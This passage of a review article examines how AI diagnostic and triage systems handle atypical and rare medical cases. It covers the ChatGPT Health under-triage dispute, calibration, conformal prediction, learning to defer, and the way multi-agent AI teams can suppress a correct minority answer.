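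Each group contained only four to nine patients. The paper's list of cases has one more correct answer than its breakdown by level, and including it would raise the first figure from 67% to 83%. That would make the decline steeper, but the study still could not show whether doctors' accuracy declines less, because Shikino and colleagues did not test any doctors. The case reports record an initial misdiagnosis, so doctors had evidently struggled with these patients too. GPT-4 is also several generations behind current models.

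In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) tested four Chinese models from around early 2025. They used 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which is common, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare immune disease that damages cartilage and can affect several organs. The models first received only the patient's history, and later the examination and test results.

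From the history alone, the models' first guess was right in 82% to 89% of the COPD cases and 7% to 36% of the polychondritis cases. With all the information, it was right in 82% to 93% of the COPD cases and 25% to 79% of the polychondritis cases. Doubao was the most accurate model on polychondritis, the rare disease, and its gap between the two diseases fell from 46 percentage points to 11. Better information removed much of the difference for some models, but two of the four still missed most of the rare cases.

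Wang and colleagues sorted the errors on the rare disease and found that the largest group, about a third, involved ignoring negative evidence, such as a test result that should have ruled out a diagnosis. A model noticed signs of the rare disease but still preferred a common one in only about 15% of the errors. So a preference for common diseases may be only part of the problem. But one disease of each kind is a weak basis for a general conclusion, and doctors also often take a long time to diagnose polychondritis.

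Models can also identify a decisive finding but explain it away. *MedEinst* (2026) tests language models on cases in which one finding should overturn the usual diagnosis, much like Meehl's broken leg. Some answers never mentioned the finding. Others mentioned it but kept the usual diagnosis without checking whether the finding ruled it out. More advanced models, such as GPT-5, sometimes invented a medical mechanism to make the finding fit the wrong diagnosis. A doctor who read only the explanation might find these answers the most convincing.

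A widely reported study of early diagnosis is less relevant than the headlines suggest. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 29 written cases in stages. At the first stage, the models had to choose every disease worth considering from a list, and their failure rates were often above 80%. Any answer that was not completely correct counted as a failure, so a model that chose five of six suitable diseases failed, even if the patient's actual disease was among the five. Business Standard reported the result as AI chatbots misdiagnosing more than 80% of early cases.

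The models' overall accuracy, including partial credit, was between 81% and 90%. They scored about 21 points lower on questions about which diseases to consider than on questions about the final diagnosis. This weakness may matter for atypical patients, whose cases can resemble early ones because a telling sign is missing. But Rao and colleagues compared stages of the same cases rather than typical and atypical patients. They also left optional reasoning settings off and did not compare the models with doctors.

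### Which cells are filled, and what newer models have changed

The table shows how much of the four-cell comparison each study supplies.

| Study | Models: typical, then atypical | People: typical, then atypical |
|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | 73%, then 34% | 91.2%, then 83.0% (medical students) |
| Anriot and colleagues | 72.2% for both together (best model) | 74.2% for both together (most experienced group) |
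| Cino and colleagues | 100%, then 0%, by choice of images | 66.2%, then 29.6% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Atypical only: 21.0% | Not tested |
| Shikino and colleagues | Atypical only: 44% within five guesses | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | 82% to 93% on a common disease, then 25% to 79% on a rare one | Not tested |

Only the anatomy test shows directly that models lose more accuracy than people. It is good evidence for general models from 2025 on simple image questions with clear answers. None of the studies, including this one, shows how much accuracy a 2026 model and an experienced doctor would each lose when diagnosing a painless heart attack.

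Newer models seem to be more accurate on difficult material overall. PanDerm beat the older network by more than 15 points on a collection that included rare lesions. Rao and colleagues found that later releases from the same company usually scored higher than earlier ones. In the anatomy test, the full GPT-5 was right on 43% of the unusual images, compared with 31% for GPT-5 Mini and 27% for GPT-5 Nano. A more capable model can therefore do better on such images, although greater size did not help the Qwen family. Some systems also outperformed individual doctors on rare diseases, which suggests progress.

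None of this shows that the accuracy gap between typical and atypical cases has narrowed, because accuracy on typical cases may have risen just as much. The low pass rate on ClinEdge doesn't show that the gap has stayed the same either, because nobody tested older models on the same cases. Running current models on the anatomy test would be an easy way to check, since Mayer and colleagues have made the questions, labels and code public and linked each image to its source. But the longer the labels stay online, the more likely a new model is to have trained on them.

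## The dispute over ChatGPT Health and emergencies that develop gradually

Most of the tests described so far asked a model to name a disease or describe an image, but patients at home often want to know how soon to see a doctor. Triage means sorting patients by urgency, and under-triage means advising less urgent care than a patient needs. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its health service for the public, on 7 January 2026. On 23 February, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, reported that it had under-triaged 52% of the emergencies they described to it. Another group replied that much of this figure was due to the format of the questions.

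### How the test worked

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 30 clinical scenarios. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood tests and heart rate. They gave ChatGPT Health 16 variants of each of these 60 descriptions and collected 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and gender. Some also added a remark from friends or family playing down the symptoms, or an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance.

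Every prompt told the model to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters. A meant monitoring the problem at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. The model had to choose even if it would normally have asked a question first.

Three physicians on the team set the correct answers separately, using published guidelines, and then resolved their differences. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90. For half of the 60 descriptions, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. In 24 of those, including suspected appendicitis and internal bleeding, the two levels were C and D, and ChatGPT Health almost always gave one of them. Only four descriptions in the original set had D as the sole correct answer, and the 52% comes entirely from those four.

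### Two patients behind the headline

The four descriptions concern two patients. One is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The other is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and early diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a shortage of insulin makes acid build up in the blood. The paper's supplement calls these "evolving" emergencies because the danger comes from how the illness is likely to progress. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested four "classic" ones with unmistakable signs. The table shows how many responses were under-triaged.

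| Emergency | With measurements | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta together | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the evolving emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%) and the classic ones in none of 128. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The rate across all six emergencies is 17%, but that figure is no more meaningful than 52%, because it depends on how many emergencies of each kind the team happened to write.

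ChatGPT Health triaged the ketoacidosis patient correctly in 27 of 32 responses, so the evidence that it fails on gradual emergencies comes largely from one asthma patient. If the 64 responses had each been about a different patient, the 95% confidence interval for the under-triage rate would be about 40% to 63%. Because they covered only two patients, they can't show how the system would do on gradual emergencies in general. One reviewer made a similar point in the journal's published peer review, that the variants had little effect on most answers, so the team had not really tested the system 960 times.

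Another reviewer suggested that ChatGPT Health did badly at the extremes because extreme cases are scarce in its training data, and Ramaswamy and colleagues adopted this as a possible explanation. The results on classic emergencies are evidence against it, because a stroke is at least as extreme as an asthma attack. The distinction between classic and evolving emergencies fits the results better, but the team drew it after seeing the first results. They also tested the classic cases on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

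### Warning signs followed by advice to wait

The asthma patient's blood contained slightly too much carbon dioxide. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast and clear the gas from their blood, so a raised level suggests they are tiring. One of ChatGPT Health's answers called the raised level "an early sign you're not ventilating as well", but also noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Another described the attack as "unstable" and in need of prompt treatment. Both recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

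The ketoacidosis patient got worse advice when the message included measurements. The answers mentioned reassuring results, such as normal potassium, alongside the abnormal results that showed ketoacidosis. One answer said the pattern best fitted "early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" and still recommended C, although even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency.

ChatGPT Health can also display a banner with a suicide helpline, a safety feature that did not depend on the four letters. For one patient who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, so the results may have affected whether it appeared. When the team tested more patients with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four of 14 descriptions, with no consistent link to either laboratory results or the severity of the risk.

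### Forced letters and free text

David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera of Macquarie University in Sydney published the first version of their reply in March 2026. They blamed the evaluation format and "not model capability" in its title. The current version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), has a second experiment and a more cautious title.

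Their first experiment gave 17 new scenarios to five general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the exam-style instructions, all five models sent the ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department in all 75 trials. For the asthma patient, the team changed only the form of the answer and ran 25 trials of each form per model. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 was right in four of the 25 trials, Gemini 3 Flash in six and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. The two Claude models were right every time in both forms.

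This shows that making a model choose from fixed options can produce a failure that disappears when it answers in free text. It is weaker evidence about the Mount Sinai result, because the team could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. Language models also wrote the scenarios, under a physician's direction. The ketoacidosis patient was much sicker than the original one, with three days of missed insulin, vomiting and fruity-smelling breath, so the 75 correct answers about that patient are weak evidence that models recognize early ketoacidosis.

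Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 variants of the original prompts for each of the two symptoms-only emergencies on two models. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only seven of the 16 variants with the original asthma patient, although it had been right in all 25 forced-letter trials with the new one. For ketoacidosis, it was right in all eight variants without a remark playing down the symptoms, but in only one of the eight with such a remark.

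### A retest with the original patients

In the second experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models all 60 original descriptions, without the added remarks or obstacles. They also had each description rewritten as a patient might put it, without changing the facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. Two language models graded the free-text answers on the four-letter scale. The table shows how often the models sent the four emergencies to the emergency department. Where a cell has two numbers, the graders disagreed.

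| Patient | Original prompt, forced letter | Original wording, free text | Patient's wording, free text | Patient's wording, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
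| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

This time, free-text answers made the results worse. Across all 60 descriptions, the models were right 81.8% of the time with the original prompt, 78.7% with the patient's wording and free-text answers, and 84.4% with the patient's wording when they had to answer with a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore dropped their earlier claim that natural conversation fixes the models' triage.

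Much of the difference seems to come from grading. For the ketoacidosis case that described only symptoms, the free-text answers typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The scale has no level for "today", which is sooner than C and later than D. The graders had to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often chose C. For the original wording, one grader found emergency advice in one of the six answers and the other found it in five. Both graders were also models being tested.

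But the format can't explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. On the asthma patient with measurements, the six models chose D in all 12 runs of the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health chose it in only three of 16 variants. It also chose C on the exact text that the other models got right. All of them had to pick a letter, so the difference must lie in the product or its underlying model. The Mount Sinai team's log lists that model as GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, which may be why ChatGPT Health did worse than the leading models in the retest.

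Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four emergencies in the variant they used. That result overstates its performance, because that variant was the only one of the 16 in which it correctly triaged the symptoms-only asthma patient.

### Conversations that nobody has tested

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company said it had designed the tool for continuing conversations, in which users can ask follow-up questions and add context.

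A reviewer had raised a similar concern before publication and suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had not tried other wordings, and added the forced choice to the paper's limitations. They also argued that real use would probably be no safer, because their descriptions were complete and clearly written, while patients' messages often aren't. But patients, unlike written descriptions, can answer questions. In the retest, 60% of the free-text answers made emergency care depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question.

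No one has tested either OpenAI's defence or the claim that real use would be no safer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing them by writing the patient's answers in advance and scoring the model's advice at the end of the conversation. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says its researchers plan to evaluate updated versions of ChatGPT Health.

### Recognition or advice?

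The physician who audited the retest disputed part of the reference standard. After reading one answer about each of the two symptoms-only emergencies, the physician judged C both appropriate and safe. The symptoms-only asthma patient may therefore be an ambiguous case, although one physician's view of two answers doesn't overturn the original panel's judgement. Without that patient, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate falls from 52% to 38%, or 18 of 48. The label for the asthma patient with measurements is more secure, because the raised carbon dioxide, low oxygen and weak breathing test result point to approaching respiratory failure.

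The ketoacidosis cases are the clearest evidence that ChatGPT Health could identify an emergency and still give the wrong advice. The supplement quotes all five under-triaged ketoacidosis answers, and four of the excerpts name the disease. The asthma cases are harder to interpret. The answers mentioned warning signs such as a raised carbon dioxide level, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT Health concluded the patient may soon be unable to breathe. It may have failed to predict how the attack would develop, and making that prediction is part of recognising a gradual emergency.

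Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap inside three smaller open models in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* They gave the models the 60 descriptions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from each model's internal activity whether emergency care was an acceptable answer. Just after the models processed the description, the probes' ranking scores were between 0.95 and 1.00, whether or not the prompt demanded a letter. By the time the models were about to answer, the scores had fallen to between 0.80 and 0.88 for two of them and to about chance for the third. The scores also fell when the models answered in free text, so this loss alone can't explain the effect of requiring a letter.

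The same experiment showed that this effect can be arbitrary. The smallest model scored 55% when it had to answer with a letter and 72% in free text. When the researchers shuffled the letters assigned to the four options, its forced-letter score rose to 70%. The other two models did better with letters than in free text, although for one of them the difference could easily be due to chance.

A model's advice can also fail to reflect its internal information when there is no forced choice. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 400 cases. Its free-text answers flagged 65 of the 144 dangerous cases (45%), while a probe of its internal activity separated dangerous from harmless cases with a score of 0.982. Part of that score may reflect writing style, because physicians wrote most of the dangerous cases, while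 most of the harmless ones were real patients' messages. A probe that detected only this difference would score about 0.83. The probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. When the researchers altered the internal activity to make the model more alert to danger, the best method corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made the model miss four of the 65 it had flagged.

Changing the instructions can also alter the advice. In a small addition to their retest, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to consider how serious a condition was separately from how soon the patient needed care. GPT-5.3 Instant's accuracy was 90.0% with this instruction, up from 86.7% when it was told only to choose a letter, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 81.7% to 66.7%.

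## Whether a system can tell that a case is unusual

A hospital could let a model handle ordinary patients and send the unusual ones to a doctor, but only if some measurable signal separates the two. The obvious signal is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. Researchers have also tried measuring how far a case is from the training data, whether several models give different answers, and how many answers remain plausible.

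### Confidence and calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top answer. Confidence is useful for sorting cases only if the model is well calibrated for each kind of case, but researchers usually measure calibration as an average over all cases. Suppose a model is 90% confident about each of 1,000 patients and right about 900 of them. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but it could be right about 840 of 900 typical patients (93%) and only 60 of 100 atypical ones.

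In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) found that, among predictions made with the same confidence, those for atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident. They tested image classifiers, text classifiers and a small language model, Alpaca 7B. They defined the atypicality of an input *x* as −max log P(*x* | *y*), taken over the possible answers *y*, where P(*x* | *y*) is how common an input like *x* is among cases whose answer is *y*. An input that is uncommon for every answer therefore gets a high score. They also proved that logistic regression, a simple statistical model, is more overconfident on atypical inputs when the data are idealised, and that the effect is larger with less training data.

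They argue that a system should report atypicality alongside confidence, because the two together are more informative than either alone.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | Usually reliable | Probably ambiguous |
| Unlike the training data | Often overconfident | Least trustworthy |

Engineers often correct overconfidence by raising a model's temperature. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that atypical inputs need a higher temperature than typical ones, so a single setting can improve results on average while making them worse for some groups. Their method varies the temperature with atypicality and adjusts each answer's score, without needing information about skin tone. On photographs of skin conditions, it reached 69% accuracy for the skin-tone group with the worst results, higher than the 63% that ordinary recalibration reached for the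 group with the best results.

### Stated confidence in current models

Users of a chatbot usually can't see its probabilities, but they can ask it to rate its own confidence. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested these ratings in three models. Higher ratings went with more agreement with the dermatologists, but all three models were overconfident. Each also gave nearly the same rating to every case, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 on a five-point scale. A clinic that referred patients whenever the rating was low would therefore miss most of the cases the dermatologists found uncertain.

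A model can also be too cautious in general but overconfident about one kind of patient. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was right every time in most test conditions, with an average confidence of 75% to 85%. The exception was moderate Alzheimer-type illness with conflicting signs of dementia and depression, where the model was right 44% of the time but 73% confident. That condition had only nine trials, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

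Models don't always perform worse on cases just because they are rare. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a test of models that read medical images and text, found fairly stable performance across common and rarer cases, and across cases experts considered easy or hard. But several models gave substantial probability to clinically unacceptable diagnoses, even when their lists also included a plausible one.

### Distance from the training data and disagreement among models

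In their skin-disease study, Roy and colleagues compared several methods for detecting conditions missing from the training data. The test set had 1,192 cases of the 26 common conditions and 937 cases of 65 rare conditions that were absent from training. The ranking scores below show how well each method separated the rare conditions from the common ones.

| Signal | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | 0.681 |
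| Low confidence in the top answer | 0.721 |
| One extra answer meaning "something else" | 0.756 |
| Separate extra answers for 68 other rare conditions | 0.794 |
| Five varied networks of the previous kind, averaged | 0.830 |

The researchers measured distance using the 512 numbers that a network computes just before its answer. They fitted a normal distribution to these numbers for each condition's training cases, and treated a case far from every distribution as suspicious. Fitting each distribution meant estimating more than 262,000 quantities, and some conditions had too few cases for that. The researchers think this is why the distance measure did badly.

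The extra answers worked better because the networks had 1,111 cases of other rare conditions to train on. The score rose from 0.731 with 17 of these conditions to 0.794 with all 68, and showed no sign of levelling off. So a developer who wants a system to detect unknown diseases still has to collect cases of rare ones. Even with the best system, setting the threshold to limit one kind of error (either missing an unseen condition or flagging a familiar one) to 5% left the other kind affecting 61% of the relevant cases.

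Averaging several networks helps most when they differ. Five networks with the same early training scored 0.816, compared with 0.830 for the five varied ones. *RareLens* (2026) measures disagreement among language models directly, by counting how many different diagnoses they rank first and calculating what share of the models support the most popular one. Neither measure can detect an error that all the models make, like those shared by the skin-image classifiers of Cino and colleagues.

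Disagreement between a model and a doctor can also be a sign that the doctor is wrong. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, experts and a model diagnosed the same 200 cases. The experts were wrong in 28 of the 42 cases where the model disagreed with them, and in 10 of the 158 where it agreed. Disagreement was a strong warning sign even though the model was less accurate than the experts. Yet the model's help did not substantially improve the experts' diagnoses, perhaps because knowing that a diagnosis may be wrong isn't enough to find the right one.

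Another limitation of distance is that it measures how unusual a case is, not how likely the model is to fail on it (Zhu, 2026, *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*). A badly lit photograph of an obvious mole may lie far from the training data, while the record of a painless heart attack may lie very close to it. A system that used distance to decide which cases to refer would then send the mole to a doctor but not the heart attack.

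### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the method requires no assumptions about the model and very few about the data.

Suppose a hospital has 19 past patients whose diagnoses are known and who were not in the training data. It runs the model on each patient and records the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. It then sorts these 19 numbers from highest to lowest and takes the 18th, because 18 is 90% of (19 + 1). If that number is 20%, the set for each new patient will contain every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 20%.

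If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 19, they are equally likely to hold any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The set leaves out the true diagnosis only if the new patient comes 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2 in 20. The guarantee therefore holds however poor the model is, although a poor one will produce longer sets.

In the earlier example, the model gives tired, sweating elderly patients a 60% chance of an infection, a 15% chance of a heart attack and a 25% chance of something else. Their sets will contain "infection" and "something else" but not "heart attack". If these probabilities are exactly right, the sets cover 850 of every 1,000 such patients and none of the 150 who are having heart attacks. If the hospital sees 1,000 of these patients and 9,000 others, it can still meet its 90% target as long as the sets cover 8,150 of the others.

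Recent studies have found such gaps in medical data. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that prediction sets for a public collection of skin images met their overall coverage target, but covered harmless moles too often and every other class, including melanoma, too rarely. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) reports that in predictions about Alzheimer's disease, high coverage of easy-to-predict patients hid low coverage of high-risk ones. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found the same shortfall for atypical photographs of everyday objects.

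The usual remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each group. But if a group has fewer than nine past patients, the system can guarantee 90% coverage only by listing every diagnosis. With eight patients, for example, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth-ranked value, which doesn't exist. The Alzheimer's study used a more complex remedy, which restored the target coverage for most high-risk groups but not for the rarest, some of which had fewer than 20 patients to set the threshold with.

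Better coverage can also make the sets less useful. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) notes that several methods that improve coverage for particular groups produce much larger sets. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues set thresholds by atypicality and confidence, the average set grew from 4.2 to 9.1 answers with one standard method but shrank from 21.3 to 15.6 with another. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual case without stronger assumptions about the data, according to proofs cited in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021).

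The guarantee is also an average over the different sets of past patients a hospital might have picked to set its threshold. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) describes this as a serious weakness in clinical use. If hospitals each used only 19 past patients, about one hospital in 12 would get a threshold that covers fewer than 80% of its future patients.

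### Learning to defer

A long prediction set is one reason to refer a case to a person. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes sending such a case to the expert with the best record of telling apart the diagnoses in the set. More often, researchers train a model directly to decide when to defer, an approach called learning to defer.

For each case, the system either answers or passes the case to an expert. The training procedure minimises the average of

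(1 − *r*) × [model wrong] + *r* × ([expert wrong] + *c*),

where *r* is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers, each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and *c* is the cost of the expert's time. The best policy is to defer whenever the expert's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than *c*. If the model has a 70% chance, the expert 85% and *c* is 0.05, the system should defer. If the expert has a 72% chance, it should answer, even though the model is quite unsure.

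How well a system defers cases depends on the information it uses to decide which ones to pass on. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added an estimate of the model's uncertainty to this information in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*. When diagnosing fluid around the lungs on X-rays, their system matched the F1 score of an ordinary deferral system while passing on 36% of patients instead of 69%.

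*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system developed mainly at Google that lets an existing diagnostic model defer to a clinician without being retrained. For each case in a tuning set, CoDoC needs the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true answer from a biopsy or laboratory test. It uses these to estimate whether the model or the clinician does better at each possible score, and then sets a range of scores within which it defers. A further setting controls how it weighs finding disease against avoiding false alarms.

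The researchers tested it on past mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In England, two readers normally examine each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Cancers detected | Healthy women flagged | Human readings per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 3.9% | 2.1 |
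| The model alone | 64.9% | 6.1% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the readers | 68.3% | 3.1% | 0.7 |

CoDoC therefore found about as many cancers as the readers and raised fewer false alarms, while requiring a third of the reading work. This was a simulation that combined the model's scores with opinions the readers had already recorded, so it can't show how readers would behave if they saw only the cases CoDoC referred to them.

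CoDoC can adapt to some groups without data identifying them. The model was worse than a single reader at clearing healthy women over 70, and CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases although it had no data on age. This recovered much of the lost accuracy, but CoDoC did not outperform the reader in this group. CoDoC's only information about a mammogram is the model's score, so it treats women with the same score identically. If the model gives an atypical cancer the same low score as thousands of healthy breasts, CoDoC will probably not defer it.

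### When the person is no better

Deferral helps only if the person does better than the model on the deferred cases. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Bangladesh. It improved three. The other two were already much better than the radiologists, and deferral brought no real gain. To check whether CoDoC's rule was the problem, the researchers fitted it to the test cases themselves, with up to ten separate ranges of scores, and the possible gain was still almost zero.

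Deferral can also make results worse. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) paired an image classifier with an expert that specialised in dogs. On pictures of anything else, the classifier was right 67% of the time and the expert 38%. When a rule based on the classifier's confidence passed a quarter of these pictures to the expert, overall accuracy fell to 62%. When it passed on 90%, accuracy fell to 40%. Low confidence shows only that a case is hard for the model, and it may be even harder for the expert.

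This could easily happen with atypical patients. In the study by Cino and colleagues, sending dermatologists the skin images that every classifier got wrong would have helped, but about seven in ten of the dermatologists' majority diagnoses would still have been wrong. Where doctors tend to misdiagnose the same kinds of cases, a deferral system trained on their past decisions may correctly learn that referring those cases to them would not help.

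### Correct minority answers in AI teams

If one member of a group recognises an unusual case, the group can still reject that member's answer. Some medical AI systems imitate a hospital team by giving several language models, called agents, roles such as radiologist or surgeon. The agents give opinions and discuss the case, and a final step combines their views. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined six such designs on 14,400 cases. They counted a minority view as suppressed only when an agent had given the right answer and the team kept the majority's wrong one.

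This happened in 5.11% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how often a team loses a correct minority answer when it has one, because most of the cases may never have had one. The rate was about 4% when teams first combined their views and between 17% and 19% in the second and third rounds. Later rounds probably contain harder cases, so the rise doesn't prove that discussion itself was the cause.

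The discussions added little new evidence, however. In 98.42% of cases, at least one agent repeated an initial view instead of checking it against the case. In 28.76%, the team treated an agent's role as a sufficient reason to accept its answer. This rose from 35% of first attempts to combine the views to 69% of third attempts.

Giving agents specialist roles did not reliably stop the team from rejecting a correct answer. In one case, a radiology agent correctly reported that the fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain were enlarged, but two other agents called them normal and the team followed the majority. In another, two specialist agents gave the right answer about a pelvic scan, but the team adopted the wrong answer from the agent labelled "Radiology".

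These rates are approximate because they come from an automated auditor that made some errors. Medical experts checked a sample of the auditor's findings, covering all ten types of failure in the study, and rejected 48 of 200 positive findings and six of 200 negative ones. The cases were benchmark questions, without the test results and conversations that accumulate in a real hospital. Zhu and colleagues recommend that such systems show doctors the vote, the dissenting reasons and any unresolved contradictions.

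### The surprisingly popular answer

Even when the dissent is shown, someone still has to decide whether it is right. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to do this without knowing the true answer. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will agree. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

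Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outvoted. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual share of "yes" votes, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

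The same reasoning could apply to a painless heart attack. Suppose 100 doctors check a patient's record for a subtle warning sign. If the patient is having a heart attack, 40% of the doctors will notice the sign and vote "heart attack". If not, 10% will think they see it and vote the same way. The majority will vote "no heart attack" in either case. Suppose too that the doctors know these percentages and that 30% of such patients are having heart attacks.

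By Bayes' rule, a doctor who sees the sign puts the risk at 0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 63%. This doctor expects the share of "heart attack" votes to be 0.63 × 40% + 0.37 × 10%, or about 29%. A doctor who doesn't see the sign puts the risk at 22% and expects a share of about 17%.

| | Actual votes for "heart attack" | Average prediction | Majority's answer | Surprisingly popular answer |
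|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is having a heart attack | 40% | 22% | No | Yes |
| Patient is not | 10% | 18% | No | No |

Weighting the votes by confidence would not reliably achieve this. Prelec and colleagues proved that the same votes and confidence levels can arise whichever answer is true, so no formula that uses only those can always identify the true answer. The predictions supply the missing information, which is how many votes each answer would normally attract.

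The proof that the method works for two possible answers assumes a very large group of people who reason perfectly and know how often others would vote each way. At least some of them must also have evidence for the right answer. The method tolerates some poor predictions. People who guess that opinion will split evenly push the result towards the majority's answer. The method can fail more dangerously if doctors underestimate how often their colleagues make careless mistakes. If 10% wrongly vote "heart attack" and the average prediction is 5%, the method will overturn a correct majority.

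Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, 48% fewer on the capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. For the skin questions, 25 dermatologists in two groups judged 80 biopsied lesions as benign or malignant. The method agreed with the biopsies better than the other ways of combining votes did, but this is weak evidence because each group had only 12 or 13 doctors. In the researchers' simulations, a study with 50 questions and 30 people would detect the method's advantage only about 40% of the time.

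The art test most closely resembles the problem of rare diseases. People who don't recognise an artwork tend to assume that it is cheap, because most artworks are. That is reasonable for one person, but a vote counts the same assumption once for every voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, while a majority vote of professionals got this right only 10% of the time. The new method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%. A panel that labels medical images could try the same method by asking each expert one more question per image.

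## What happens when a model disagrees with radiologists in breast screening

Breast screening gives unusually direct evidence of what happens to a correct minority view. In many European programmes, two people read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), any disagreement is settled at a meeting, and a biopsy or a later screening round usually shows whether the woman had cancer. Several programmes have tried adding AI, and researchers have counted how often radiologists accepted the AI's reading when it differed from theirs and how often that reading was right.

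### Two readers and a meeting

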